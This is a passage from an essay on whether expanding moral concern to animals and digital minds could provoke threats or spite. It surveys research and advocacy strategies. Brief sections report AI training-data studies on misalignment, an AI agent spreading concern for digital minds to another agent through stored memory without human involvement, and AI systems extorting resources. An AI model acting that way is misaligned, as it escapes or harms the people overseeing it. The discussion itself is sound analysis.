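Experiments that change a model's training text give stronger evidence that writing can shape its values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 artificial documents that portrayed concern for animals as a normal part of competent decision-making. It scored 77 percent on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on compassionate answers to questions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first model learned from about 27 times as much relevant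 text. Training on the animal documents also made models more compassionate towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned.

Concern therefore spread easily from one kind of being to another, but it wore off. After 5,000 examples of unrelated training, the two models scored almost the same, at about 52 percent. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a more lasting effect when they added text about AI during a model's initial training. Documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced the model's misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent, and later training weakened the effect without removing it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest the order of training may explain the difference, since they added their documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

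Training text can also make a model worse. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about misbehaving AI systems noticeably increased misaligned behaviour. If people wrote many stories in which mistreated AI systems take revenge, models might learn to play that role. But the experiment measured misalignment in general, not vengefulness or spite. Public training text would also include writing by both campaigners and their critics, and there is no obvious reason why a model would adopt the critics' resentment.

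Models can also spread moral concern to each other. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), an AI agent called Fern concluded after a conversation with another agent that minds like its own deserve moral consideration. Fern later read this in its stored memory and contacted a third agent, Grove, to raise the subject. If AI systems did this widely, concern for digital minds could grow among them without a human campaign, perhaps faster than among the people who oversee them. A single example doesn't show how often this happens or whether the recipients would give anything up for digital minds.

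### What developers want their models to value

Developers' published plans for their models already differ. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company wants its model, Claude, to have. It lists the welfare of animals and all sentient beings among the things Claude should weigh, along with others such as privacy, creativity and the rule of law. It also treats harm to non-human beings as a reason against an action. Anthropic wants to take seriously the possibility that Claude itself has interests that matter, which sets it apart from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026).

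Listing a value does not guarantee that a model will act on it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the company's intentions. *Claude's Constitution* also applies only to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. Some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it, so even systems from one developer might not all have the same moral circle.

OpenAI gives its models less of a moral mission. Its *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as fundamentally a tool and centers its strictest limits on human safety and human rights. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The models should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in that order of authority. If a system like this controlled valuable resources, someone trying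 to extort those resources would mainly need to know what the people instructing it cared about. Advocacy that persuaded those people could then give the extortionist leverage, even if the system itself cared about nothing.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, opposes moral concern for AI systems altogether. Suleyman (2026) argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that AI systems cannot suffer and that training them to think they might deserve rights could make them impossible to control. In October 2026, Anthropic banned sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Harkness (2026) criticised the change in *Anthropic’s Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI*.

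These disagreements make uneven moral circle expansion among AI systems quite plausible. One powerful system might try to protect digital minds while another treats them as ordinary software. Suleyman wants to keep AI under human control, not to upset people who care about it. A system built on that view would be indifferent to digital minds, so it could still threaten to harm them to get what it wants. It would be spiteful only if its developers or training added something else.

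### Agents with no human ancestry in their values

Some future agents might have values that do not come from human morality, such as an AI whose training accidentally gives it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, or an extraterrestrial civilisation. A civilisation that never encountered today's campaigns cannot resent them. It might still be spiteful because of its own evolution or history, but advocates on Earth would not have caused that spite. They could affect its behaviour only by changing the values of those it eventually targets.

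An AI with unintended goals is a less clear-cut case, since it may have learned about the campaigns from human text. If its only goal is to make paperclips, knowing that campaigners insulted meat-eaters gives it no reason to take offence. But if training also gave it a human-like desire for revenge, its values would partly come from humans, and it would belong with the AI systems discussed above.

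Such an AI could, however, have read everything people have published about hens and digital minds, and could estimate what people would give up to protect them. Aliens would have to work this out from conversations or from how a civilisation behaved. Neither could use this information unless it met an agent that cared and had something to offer. If an AI with unintended goals took complete control of the Earth, nobody would be left to extort. Anthis lists an AI of this kind among the possible futures that moral circle expansion might not affect. The danger arises when such an agent has to share power with a caring one, as in the scenario where rivals use a humane AI's concern to extort its resources.

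### Whether expansion into space favours indifference

Expansion into space might favour agents who don't care about suffering. The argument involves two groups competing to settle the stars. Both want to create as much happiness as possible, but only one also wants to avoid suffering. That group has to slow down whenever expansion might cause suffering, for example because simulations that would help it plan might contain minds that suffer. The other group can ignore these risks. Over time, the civilisations that care least about suffering should therefore tend to control the most territory.

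The caring group could try to settle first and deal with suffering later, but it would still have to prepare for conflict before it meets a rival and check its simulations before it runs them. It also has more to lose if someone corrupts its values, so it has to put more resources into protecting them. Its members could instead join the indifferent group and argue for caution from within, but that group might ignore or exclude them because they slow it down.

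How much this matters depends on the kind of competition. Suppose two civilisations start a million light years apart and both spread at almost the speed of light. If the caring one first spends 1,000 years planning, the border will end up about 500 light years closer to its home, only 0.1 percent of the distance it would otherwise have covered. But within one civilisation, small differences in growth can compound. If compassionate colonies multiply by 10 percent less than the others in each wave of settlement, they fall from half of all colonies to about 11 percent after 20 waves. Lock-in wouldn't prevent this, because agents whose values never change can still be outnumbered.

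If this effect were strong, it would leave a compassionate minority surrounded by much larger indifferent powers. Threats depend on this kind of uneven moral circle expansion, and the indifferent powers would lack the sympathy that keeps most humans from carrying out threats. But the minority would have few resources to hand over, so threatening it would gain the threatener less. Compassionate agents who gave in would also lose territory, so those who remained would tend to be the ones who refused. Advocacy today would then make little difference, for better or worse, because later competition would undo most of it.

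A weaker selection effect could be more dangerous, because it would leave both caring and indifferent agents with substantial power. Even then, the argument is a reason to expect indifference rather than spite. Spite wastes resources, so competition in space should usually select against it too. The most likely opponent of a caring civilisation would be one that saw that civilisation's concern for others as a way to get something else.

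The table rates the ways each kind of agent might harm beings in a target's wider moral circle. "Weak" means the mechanism is possible but would require several other things to go wrong.

| Future agent | Threats that exploit the wider concern | Spite that the campaign caused | Spite from other causes that attacks the wider concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human factions and their descendants | Plausible | Weak, but plausible if lock-in comes soon | Plausible |
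| AI systems shaped by human text and developers | Plausible | Weak | Plausible |
| Agents with no human ancestry in their values | Plausible, if they meet a caring agent | Excluded | Weak |

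## Whether wider concern would cause more suffering than it prevents

A wider moral circle could provoke threats and spite and still be worth having. In expectation, it increases overall suffering only if it causes more through deliberate harm than it prevents by reducing indifference.

### The break-even point

Suppose indifference has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with 1 unit of suffering. Advocacy reduces that chance by a tenth, to 18 percent, which prevents 0.02 units of expected suffering. Suppose also that a deliberate catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening, and that advocacy raises it by a tenth, to 1.1 percent. The two effects cancel out if the deliberate catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as the other one. If it would be 10 times as bad, advocacy adds 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 units and is still beneficial, but if it would be 30 times as bad, advocacy adds 0.03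 units and does more harm than good.

All these numbers are invented. Changing them one at a time shows which ones decide the result.

| Change to the example | Suffering saved | Added chance of deliberate harm | Severity at which the effects cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.1 points | 20 |
| Indifference has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe | 0.005 | 0.1 points | 5 |
| Indifference has a 30% chance | 0.03 | 0.1 points | 30 |
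| Deliberate harm starts at 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.01 points | 200 |
| Advocacy doubles the chance of deliberate harm | 0.02 | 1 point | 2 |

The campaign's strength doesn't affect whether it does more good than harm, as long as both effects scale together. A campaign a tenth as strong would save 0.002 and add 0.01 points, and the effects would still cancel out at 20. Doubts about whether advocacy changes much are therefore a reason to spend the money elsewhere, but not to think advocacy is harmful.

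The last row shows that the result depends heavily on what causes deliberate harm. A sadistic dictator would torture prisoners whether or not anybody else cared about them. If nine tenths of the risk has causes like this, advocacy that doubled the remaining tenth would raise the total by only 10 percent. Advocacy might also remove some of the risk, since a ruler who cares about digital minds won't set out to torture them. If it removed more risk than it added, the severity of deliberate harm would be a reason to support advocacy.

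### What indifference has already done

Indifference has long caused suffering on a huge scale. DiGiovanni thinks the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. The meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and the number had reached about 70 billion by 2020. Anthis and Paez also point to the trillions of fish that people kill by decompression or suffocation in air, and to chickens bred to grow so fast that some collapse under their own weight. Hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer. Torturers may have made individual victims suffer more than a caged hen does, but they have had far fewer victims.

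Anthis and Paez also argue that societies have far more often denied concern to beings who deserved it than given it to beings who didn't. They therefore expect a moral circle that is too small to do more damage than one that is too large. This history is good evidence about indifference but weaker evidence about threats. Nobody has yet been able to create victims on a computer to pressure a rival, so we can't learn from history how often somebody would.

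Wider concern prevents suffering only if it changes behaviour. Anthis and Paez point out that the British slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament banned it in 1807, which suggests that moral campaigning achieved something economic change would not have. But the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at about 5 or 6 percent since 1999, although most Americans believe farmed animals feel pain much as people do.

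In 2018 Anthis estimated a roughly 5 to 30 percent chance that the moral circle will fail to reach all sentient beings, but called the estimate very intuitive and was not prepared to justify it. The second and third rows of the table use the two ends of that range. These rows probably overstate the case for expansion, because a civilisation could ignore some minds without making them suffer.

Anthis expected future people to care about elephants and chimpanzees anyway, and worried more about small or strange minds, such as a sentient program that mines asteroids and has no face to show distress. Advocacy could make the most difference to these minds. But they are also the victims a threatener could create most easily, so much of the benefit and much of the added risk may come from caring about the same beings.

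The benefit also depends on how hard it is to build a useful mind that doesn't suffer. If it is very easy, DiGiovanni expects that digital workers are unlikely to suffer by default. If it is difficult, some agents won't make the effort. Advocacy prevents the most suffering between these extremes, where a caring civilisation would make the effort to spare the workers but an indifferent one wouldn't.

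### How much worse deliberate harm could be

The sceptical case rests mostly on how severe the suffering could be. An indifferent employer of digital minds gains nothing from their suffering and would remove it if that made them work better, whereas an agent trying to frighten a rival has a reason to make the suffering as intense as it can.

Total suffering also depends on how many resources go into causing it. Imagine an indifferent civilisation that uses 10 percent of its resources on minds that suffer, and an equally rich threatener that uses 0.1 percent on minds that suffer 100 times as intensely. They cause the same amount of suffering. To cause 20 times as much, the threatener would have to use 2 percent of its resources, or make its victims suffer 2,000 times as intensely. A threatener that wants resources for something else has little reason to do either, whereas an industry keeps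 growing while it is profitable. A ratio of 20 seems most plausible if the agent wants the harm for its own sake, or has irrevocably committed to a very large punishment.

DiGiovanni describes moral views that give the worst suffering absolute priority, so that no amount of milder suffering can outweigh it. Someone who holds such a view should ignore the ratio and ask only which future contains more of the worst suffering. This doesn't necessarily favour the sceptic, because indifference can produce extreme suffering too, as when slaughterhouses sometimes scald chickens alive by accident.

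A sceptic can also cite DiGiovanni's caution that broad changes in values can go wrong in more ways than targeted work. Someone who studies how AI systems could bargain without destructive conflict, for example, changes fewer things and can understand them better. Broad campaigns can also cancel each other out. If one group lobbies governments to explore space and another lobbies against it, both may waste effort they could have put into a compromise.

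But DiGiovanni considers it unclear which approach is better under deep uncertainty. Targeted work relies more on a detailed account of how things will go wrong, and that account may be mistaken. Targeted work can also backfire, since research that makes AI systems follow their designers' wishes would help a malevolent designer, or one who wants to fill the galaxy with life and gives little thought to how that life feels.

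People who take the conflict worry seriously have not given up on expansion. Baumann, who warned in 2019 that compassion might increase deliberate harm, says in the interview *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on moral circle expansion* that excluding some beings usually has quite bad results. He calls work on this a plausible priority, along with fixing politics. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Update and fundraising call* (2026) seeks $100,000 for one or two researchers to do more targeted work, developing policies on AI or space. The request shows where a small research group thinks extra money would help, but doesn't imply that the group considers value change harmful.

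### Whether adversaries come to care too

In the worked example, advocacy makes potential targets care more but doesn't change their adversaries. If adversaries also come to care about the victims, they lose something by hurting them.

The threatener in the earlier model demands 10 and loses 5 by inflicting 100 units of suffering, so it makes the threat whenever the chance of refusal is below two thirds. If it would give up 0.05 to prevent each unit of suffering, it loses 10 by carrying out the threat, and the limit falls to a half. If it would give up 0.2, it loses 25, and the limit is about 29 percent. The target also has more reason to doubt a threat from somebody who would hate to carry it out. In the model of spite, when spite is mild, a spiteful agent's own concern about suffering can be enough to prevent the harm, even if that concern is only a small fraction of its rival's.

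If everyone cared about animals, civilisations could still fight over territory, but they would have more reason to leave the animals out of it. If only the potential adversaries came to care, there would be less suffering, because they would treat their own animals and digital minds better and be less willing to use them as hostages.

Whether advocacy does more harm than good can therefore depend on how evenly concern spreads. Suppose uneven expansion adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of deliberate harm and general expansion removes 0.05. If the two are equally likely, advocacy adds 0.025 points on average, and deliberate harm would have to be 80 times as bad as the harm from indifference to cancel the benefit, instead of 20 times. If general expansion is more than twice as likely as uneven expansion, advocacy reduces both kinds of harm on average.

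Some psychological research suggests that moral circle expansion will be uneven, and that the people slowest to extend concern to new beings may also be the quickest to harm a rival group. Anthis and Paez cite studies that link low concern for animals to racial prejudice and to social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. They draw a more hopeful conclusion, that concern for one outlying group makes concern for others easier. If so, persuading people with these attitudes to care about animals might also make them less hostile to human rivals. But much of the evidence is correlational, so it can't show that changing one attitude would change the other.

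Even a campaign that persuaded every human faction would probably not extend this protection to aliens or to AI systems with unintended goals.

### Caring about more beings and creating more of them

Wider concern could increase suffering even if nobody made a threat. Tomasik's warning about compassion, which Vinding quotes, also applies to digital minds, because people who care about them in a general way may want to create as many happy ones as possible. They might settle space to do that, and some of the minds created there would suffer.

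Vinding notes that many widely held moral views favour larger populations of the beings who matter, provided their lives meet certain conditions, which are often loose. Some people who include animals in their moral circle still approve of breeding and eating them if the animals' lives are good on balance, and a few think that even most lives on factory farms might meet this condition.

A civilisation could set very strict conditions for accepting suffering and still permit an enormous amount of it. Vinding imagines one that accepts a day of the worst suffering only in return for ten years of the most sublime happiness. If it creates 10³⁰ beings who each live for a century, it could accept more than 10²⁸ years of the worst suffering. If it demanded 10¹⁵ times as much happiness for each day of suffering, it could still accept more than 10,000 billion years.

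Anthis and Paez use a different thought experiment to show why people disagree about such trades. Someone can create a world with a 99 percent chance that everyone in it will live a better life than any human ever has, and a 1 percent chance that everyone will live in torment. Some people would create the world because bliss is so much more likely. Anthis and Paez expect others to refuse once they vividly imagine the torment. Both groups could have equally wide moral circles.

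However, a narrow moral circle doesn't keep populations small. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, notes that humans are already creating new beings who have moral standing or might have it in future. Farmers breed tens of billions of chickens because chickens are useful, and greater concern for chickens would probably mean fewer of them. Digital workers could multiply for the same reason. If an indifferent civilisation created 10 billion of them and 40 percent suffered severely, a caring civilisation that created 100 billion minds would cause less suffering if fewer than 4 percent of them suffered severely. Caring about the minds should help lower that percentage, but it would have to fall by more than 90 percent.

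The population argument relies on fewer assumptions than the one about threats and spite. It doesn't require a hostile power, a failed bargain or a grudge, and it applies even if one compassionate government controls everything. Wider concern is therefore more likely to backfire in this way, though the victims would probably suffer less intensely than victims of deliberate torture. The argument's importance also depends on one's ethics. Someone who thinks that many happy lives can make up for a few miserable ones may welcome the larger population, whereas torturing simulated animals to extort territory is bad under almost any moral view.

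### Deeper concern for suffering and other changes in values

Vinding still considers moral circle expansion quite beneficial in expectation, but promoting a stronger concern for suffering seems to Vinding more beneficial and significantly less likely to backfire in unexpected circumstances. It would be best to do both, because people who hate suffering but ignore most sentient beings will leave most suffering alone, and people who care about all sentient beings but accept suffering too readily may create a great deal of it. The essay, first published in 2018, also appears in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023).

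This remedy works better against overpopulation than against extortion, a problem Vinding's essay doesn't discuss. A civilisation that hates suffering will be slow to create minds that might suffer, but it will also give up more to stop a rival from torturing them. In the model where the threatener chooses its demand, deeper concern about suffering raised the expected harm.

In *Moral circle expansion isn't the key value change we need*, Schubert (2022) raises a different doubt, about whether expanding the moral circle is the most important change in values for people who want to improve the quality of the future, provided that humanity survives. Expansion could still be good. The gap between what Americans believe about farmed animals and what they eat supports Schubert's doubt.

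*Beyond the Expanding Circle* makes a related criticism of the metaphor. If expanding the circle only means giving moral standing to beings who lacked it, the metaphor leaves out other kinds of moral progress, such as reforming institutions and changing which values take priority. A society could also provisionally protect beings whose moral status is uncertain without adding them to its circle, and this might prevent large-scale harm before public attitudes catch up.

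Another option is to focus on reducing hatred. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* suggests that harming beings may be easier than helping them, and raises the question of whether preventing their exclusion deserves more attention. If a small group with cheap computing power could torment more minds than a large, kind population could rescue, the number of people who care would matter less than the number who want to do harm. The paper also suggests, very tentatively, that attitudes are a more important target than behaviour because changing them could do more good, but that promoting changes in behaviour may carry slightly less risk of backfiring.

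### Whether anyone can estimate these effects

All of this assumes that people can say something useful about the far future, which many doubt. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. An action may have enormous long-run effects, and if nobody has any idea whether those are good or bad on balance, people can infer very little about the action's total effect from the effects they can predict.

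The break-even comparison is vulnerable to this objection. A cautious person might say only that advocacy prevents between 0.005 and 0.03 units of suffering, where one unit is the harm from indifference, that it adds between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points to the chance of deliberate harm, and that such harm would be between 1 and 1,000 times as bad as the harm from indifference. Advocacy could then prevent 300 times as much suffering as it adds, or add 200 times as much as it prevents. Averaging doesn't help much, because two reasonable methods give opposite answers about whether advocacy is good. With the midpoint of each range, advocacy adds about 16 times as much suffering as it prevents. With the geometric mean, which treats a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease as equally large steps, it prevents slightly more than it adds.

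Anthis thought calculations like these were highly useful, even when they seem hopelessly speculative, as long as people work hard to correct for bias. They show which disagreements matter, but they can't supply evidence that nobody has, and Anthis acknowledged that views on the subject come mostly from intuition. Anthis also noted that vegans and people with friends in the animal movement may find the case for expansion too convincing. People who spend their careers studying extortion could have the opposite bias.

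DiGiovanni discusses a partial answer to cluelessness. If lock-in comes soon, and some of the lasting states it could produce are more prone to extreme suffering than others, people only have to predict which actions make a bad state less likely, rather than trace every later consequence. This helps less with moral circle expansion than with most things, because advocates and sceptics could agree that a campaign makes a compassionate lock-in more likely and still disagree about whether that state, surrounded by less compassionate rivals, would contain more suffering. DiGiovanni acknowledges that it may be very hard to tell which lasting states are worse.

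A second answer doesn't depend on predicting the far future. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* and the essay before it, Vinding doubts that people are completely clueless about long-term consequences but asks what they should do if they are. Someone might be 95 percent confident that all consequences matter equally and 5 percent confident that only those they can reasonably assess matter. If the first view offers no advice because nobody can assess the total, the second can still guide them. In one of Vinding's simple models, with a steadily growing population and less weight on distant effects, 99 percent of the value that people can influence lies within the next 700 years. In another, which allows for expansion into space, almost all of it lies within 10,000 years.

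These horizons don't automatically exclude threats, since AI systems capable of creating digital victims could exist well within 700 years. Whether to count the threats depends on whether anybody can assess the risk. If nobody can, the comparison excludes both the benefits to digital minds in distant galaxies and the threats against them. Most of what remains is the animals on farms today, which favours campaigns that reliably help them.

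Vinding reaches a similar conclusion by asking how a good person would act. A general who could stop soldiers from torturing people should do so without working out the consequences for the next million years, and somebody who can save either 10 or 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive should save the 1,000. A person who accepts this has a reason to support a campaign that spares hens, but still has no evidence that the campaign will reduce suffering in the long run. A sceptic who thinks the risk of threats can be assessed may reasonably still oppose it.

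## How advocates could avoid provoking conflict

Advocates choose what to say about their opponents, whom to ally with and how much to demand. Some of these choices cause resentment without helping hens or digital minds.

### What makes advocacy toxic

In *Can We Talk?* (2022), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson separates claims about what people should do from claims about what people are worth. "We should ban battery cages because hens suffer in them" is about conduct, and "people who buy those eggs are monsters" is about character. She thinks discussion turns toxic when people hear every claim about conduct as an attack on their character, and defend their standing instead of considering the problem. For example, in 2021 the board of Marathon County, Wisconsin, considered declaring the county "a community for all" because Black and Hmong residents faced discrimination there. White opponents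 replied that they were the ones being unfairly stigmatised.

Careful wording won't always prevent conflict, since meat-eaters tend to expect harsher judgment from vegetarians than vegetarians express. But four habits make conflict more likely, and each supports a different step of the argument that moral circle expansion could backfire.

| Habit | Example | What avoiding it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
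| Contempt for opponents | Calling people who eat meat stupid or evil | The motive for spite |
| Tying the cause to one faction | Making concern for digital minds a badge of one political party | Uneven expansion, since members of other parties can care without changing sides |
| Demands that leave no room for compromise | Rejecting every reform short of abolition | The failure to reach a deal, which turns threats into actual harm |
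| Talk of punishment | Promising to put farmers on trial once attitudes change | The grievance that makes opponents vengeful, and their reason to fight before the campaigners gain power |

Tying the cause to one faction may be the most damaging of these in the long run, because a political division can last much longer than annoyance at rude campaigners. It also lets the other faction use the first one's concern as leverage, however polite the campaign is.

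### Conversations without judgment

Some campaigners have had more success by exchanging stories than by arguing. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 American voters. In one, canvassers went door to door before the 2018 elections to discuss unauthorised immigrants. They asked for voters' opinions, didn't criticise hostile remarks, talked about immigrants they knew and asked voters about a time when somebody had shown them compassion. They then corrected misconceptions and explained their own view. A second group of voters, chosen at random, heard only the corrections and arguments, and a third had a brief chat about an unrelated subject.

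The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The full conversation took about 11 minutes and improved attitudes by 0.08 of a standard deviation, averaged over surveys taken up to about four and a half months later. Voters assigned to it strongly supported 33 percent of the pro-immigrant policies on average, compared with 29 percent among those who had chatted about something else. These averages include people who opened the door but declined to talk. Among those who talked, the effect was about 0.12 of a standard deviation. By the last survey, the change in policy views was still clearly distinguishable from zero, but the fall in prejudice was not. Two further experiments on prejudice against transgender people found effects of 0.08 in person and 0.04 by phone.

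These changes are small, but they lasted for months on subjects where people rarely change their minds. Anderson's explanation is that listening attentively shows respect, so voters don't feel attacked for who they are. Kalla and Broockman's later paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), supports "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. A hen can't describe its experiences, but someone who has worked on an egg farm could do so on its behalf. Digital minds present the opposite difficulty, because a language model can produce a moving story about its suffering whether or not it feels anything.

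Kalla and Broockman tested the method only on attitudes towards people. *A top-effective public outreach* describes a related questioning method for farmed animals, but it is a practitioner's report based on a few hundred conversations over ten years, not a trial. The canvassing experiments also measured what voters thought of immigrants, not what they thought of the campaigners, which is what spite depends on.

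Research on political parties comes closer to measuring that. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* describes online conversations between strangers from opposing parties. Talking about their idea of a perfect day made them dislike the other party less, but the improvement did not last. Discussing their own party's strengths or the other party's flaws did not reduce their dislike. The evidence that friendly conversation persuades people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces lasting goodwill between rival groups.

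Chatbots could make these conversations much cheaper. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) drew on the canvassing research to design a chatbot that argued for giving undocumented immigrants access to public benefits. Support rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points of that remained five weeks later. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments with 1,358 participants that empathetic dialogue and roleplay with a model raised support for refugees, including in Kenya. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that talking to a model that represented the other party reduced hostility towards that party. Campaigners could use such tools to reach groups they would never otherwise meet, which would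 make concern spread more evenly, but their opponents could also use them to argue the other way.

### Arguments in the audience's own values

People who try to persuade their opponents usually give the reasons they find persuasive themselves. Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, asked 93 American liberals to convince conservatives to support same-sex marriage. Of these, 74 percent appealed to values that liberals emphasise, such as fairness, and only 9 percent to values that conservatives emphasise, such as loyalty. About a third contradicted conservative values outright. Conservatives did much the same when writing for liberals.

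Feinberg and Willer then tested arguments tailored to the audience. In an experiment with 261 people, some read that same-sex couples were proud and patriotic Americans, some read that all citizens deserve equal treatment, and the rest read about the history of skiing. On a five-point scale, support for same-sex marriage among conservatives who read the patriotic version was 0.58 points higher than among those who read the fairness version. It was also 0.52 points higher than in the skiing group, so the patriotic argument increased support and did not merely avoid a backlash. Similarly, liberals became more favourable to military spending when an article described the army as a way out of poverty.

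Participants gave their opinions right after reading, so these experiments can't show whether the changes lasted. Feinberg and Willer cite one study of recycling in which similar messages had an effect over 14 weeks. Their own experiments did not cover animals or AI. *The Argument and Some Objections*, which examines their earlier work on climate change, finds weaknesses in the theory behind the method and calls its apparent success a puzzle. Advocates would therefore do better to test their messages than to rely on a theory about what conservatives or liberals value.

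The method can also win support for a policy without widening anyone's concern. In another of the experiments, conservatives became more favourable to Barack Obama's health care law after reading that a lack of insurance meant more unclean, infected and diseased Americans. A campaign that described battery cages as filthy could get them banned while making hens seem repulsive. The ban would still spare hens, and it would give a threatener very little new leverage because its supporters wouldn't give up much to protect a hen. But those supporters would have no reason to protect digital minds, because digital minds don't spread disease.

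### Changes that ask nobody to convert

A good substitute can spare animals even if nobody changes their mind about them. When cafeterias at the University of Cambridge raised the share of vegetarian options from a quarter to a half, sales of vegetarian meals rose by about 40 to 80 percent. Messages can also appeal to interests other than concern for animals. Thomas-Walters and colleagues (2025) showed 4,871 Americans presentations built at random from 14 modules on subjects such as health, the environment and animal suffering. Participants then valued a meat product and a plant-based one, with real stakes. The average presentation raised the plant-based product's value relative to the meat by $10.05, although the effect varied a lot with the content and the audience.

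Substitutes have an unusual advantage here because they reduce the suffering that indifference causes without changing how much people care. For example, if a society stops using cages because another system is cheaper, a threatener gains no new leverage over it.

But substitutes still leave some people worse off, and bans on cultivated meat show how ranchers and their allies may respond. Substitutes also work only where people give up little by sparing the victims, which may not be true of digital workers.

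### Whether spreading values is a zero-sum game

In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) made a more general case for restraint, doubting that people should try to change society's long-term values at all, because even success would not be particularly desirable. Baumann restates the reasoning as a claim about a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what another loses. If one group spends money to spread its values, others spend money to spread opposing ones, and the balance stays where it was. The argument about threats and spite is more pessimistic, because the rivals could end up hostile as well as poorer.

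Baumann doesn't accept the conclusion, arguing that many converts to a wider moral circle would otherwise have been selfish, so no rival moral view loses a supporter. Advocacy also gives people reasons that help them work out what they would believe on reflection, which is good for everyone. It is a problem for cooperation only where it simply promotes one side's values. Groups in ordinary politics already do roughly this, campaigning for their own priorities and then compromising in parliament. Baumann thinks this works reasonably well, though it isn't ideal.

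Baumann also argues, less convincingly, that even pure promotion benefits the two sides on balance unless their values are complete opposites. Suppose each of two movements values a supporter's work at 10 if the supporter works for its own cause and at 2 if they work for the other. When one movement converts a supporter of the other, it gains 8 and its rival loses 8. The combined value stays at 12, minus the cost of the campaign. The overlap in values makes each conversion matter less to both sides, but it doesn't create a combined gain.

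The dispute therefore depends largely on whom a campaign converts. Hardly anyone has firm views about digital minds yet, so advocates who reach undecided people take little away from a rival movement. They may still hurt somebody's interests. For example, a company that planned to run digital workers as cheaply as possible would lose money if its customers began to care about those workers, even if the company had no moral view of its own.

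### Trading with people who disagree

Tomasik's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) argues that groups with different values should help each other's causes when doing so requires little sacrifice, unless the other side proves uncooperative. Even a group that doesn't care at all about the other side's values has reason to do this, because groups that deal with each other repeatedly can return favours, and a reputation for cooperation makes others more willing to bargain.

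*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) adds that agents competing for power may each expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. Suppose one group wants to fill the galaxy with happy minds, another wants to prevent suffering, and each has an even chance of winning a fight. Fighting gives each an expected 50 percent of what it wants. If they agree to create the happy minds under strict safeguards, each might get 80 percent. Tomasik suggests encouraging such bargains through moral tolerance, democracy, trade and global governance.

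In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Toby Ord used the term "moral trade" for exchanges that are possible because the parties' moral views differ. For example, a meat-eater who worries about global poverty could give up meat in return for a vegetarian's donation to a poverty charity. Both would think the trade made the world better, and neither would have to change the other's moral views.

Wider concern makes these trades possible for the same reason it makes threats possible. Suppose a company saves 2 by using software that suffers, and a government would pay up to 10 to stop it. If the government pays the company 5 to switch, the company is 3 better off and the government 5 better off. But if the company had started using the software only so that somebody would pay it to stop, the same payment would be a ransom. The government has to guess whether the company would have used the software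 without the prospect of payment, and paying a ransom by mistake encourages more extortion.

### The Effective Altruism Foundation's guidelines

*EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) asks people who write about s-risks (risks of vast future suffering) to avoid giving readers the impression that human extinction might be good. It also asks them to present opposing views fairly, promote compromise, and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) feared that somebody might turn to violence if they believed that the future would be bad on balance and that they should take such ideas literally and act on their own calculations whatever others thought.

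The guidelines were partly a trade, in which Nick Beckstead wrote a matching set to encourage organisations focused on extinction risk to communicate more cooperatively with people focused on suffering. The foundation expected to gain trust, joint research retreats with leading AI alignment researchers, and better access to large donors.

Some of Vollmer and colleagues' advice would suit an animal campaign, although their concern was violence rather than farmers' anger, and they explicitly took no position on whether moral advocacy in general is cooperative. They suggested imagining how the least sophisticated reader might misunderstand a text, and asking people with different values for comments.

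Restraint like this can make a group less open. The guidelines recommended discussing practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning that the future could be bad overall, and suggested sharing riskier material privately. They told writers not to lie, and to choose honesty over cooperation if the two conflicted. But private circulation keeps critics from correcting mistakes, and outsiders who learn of it may become more suspicious. A small group that tones down its central beliefs partly to stay on good terms with donors may also find it hard to tell cooperation from conformity. The advice about vivid descriptions would especially hamper animal campaigners, who rely heavily on undercover films.

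It is hard to say whether the guidelines worked. The foundation knew of no acts of aggression when it wrote them, so a later absence of violence would be weak evidence that they helped.

### Whether milder messages change less

A bigger demand could persuade people that a problem is more serious, so moderate advocates might give up some influence. Espinosa and Treich tested this in *Moderate Versus Radical NGOs* (2021) with 307 participants in Rennes, France, whose average age was 22. Some read a text that ended by asking people to eat fewer animal products and avoid those from intensive farms. Others read the same facts, followed by a call to stop using animal products altogether. A comparison group read nothing.

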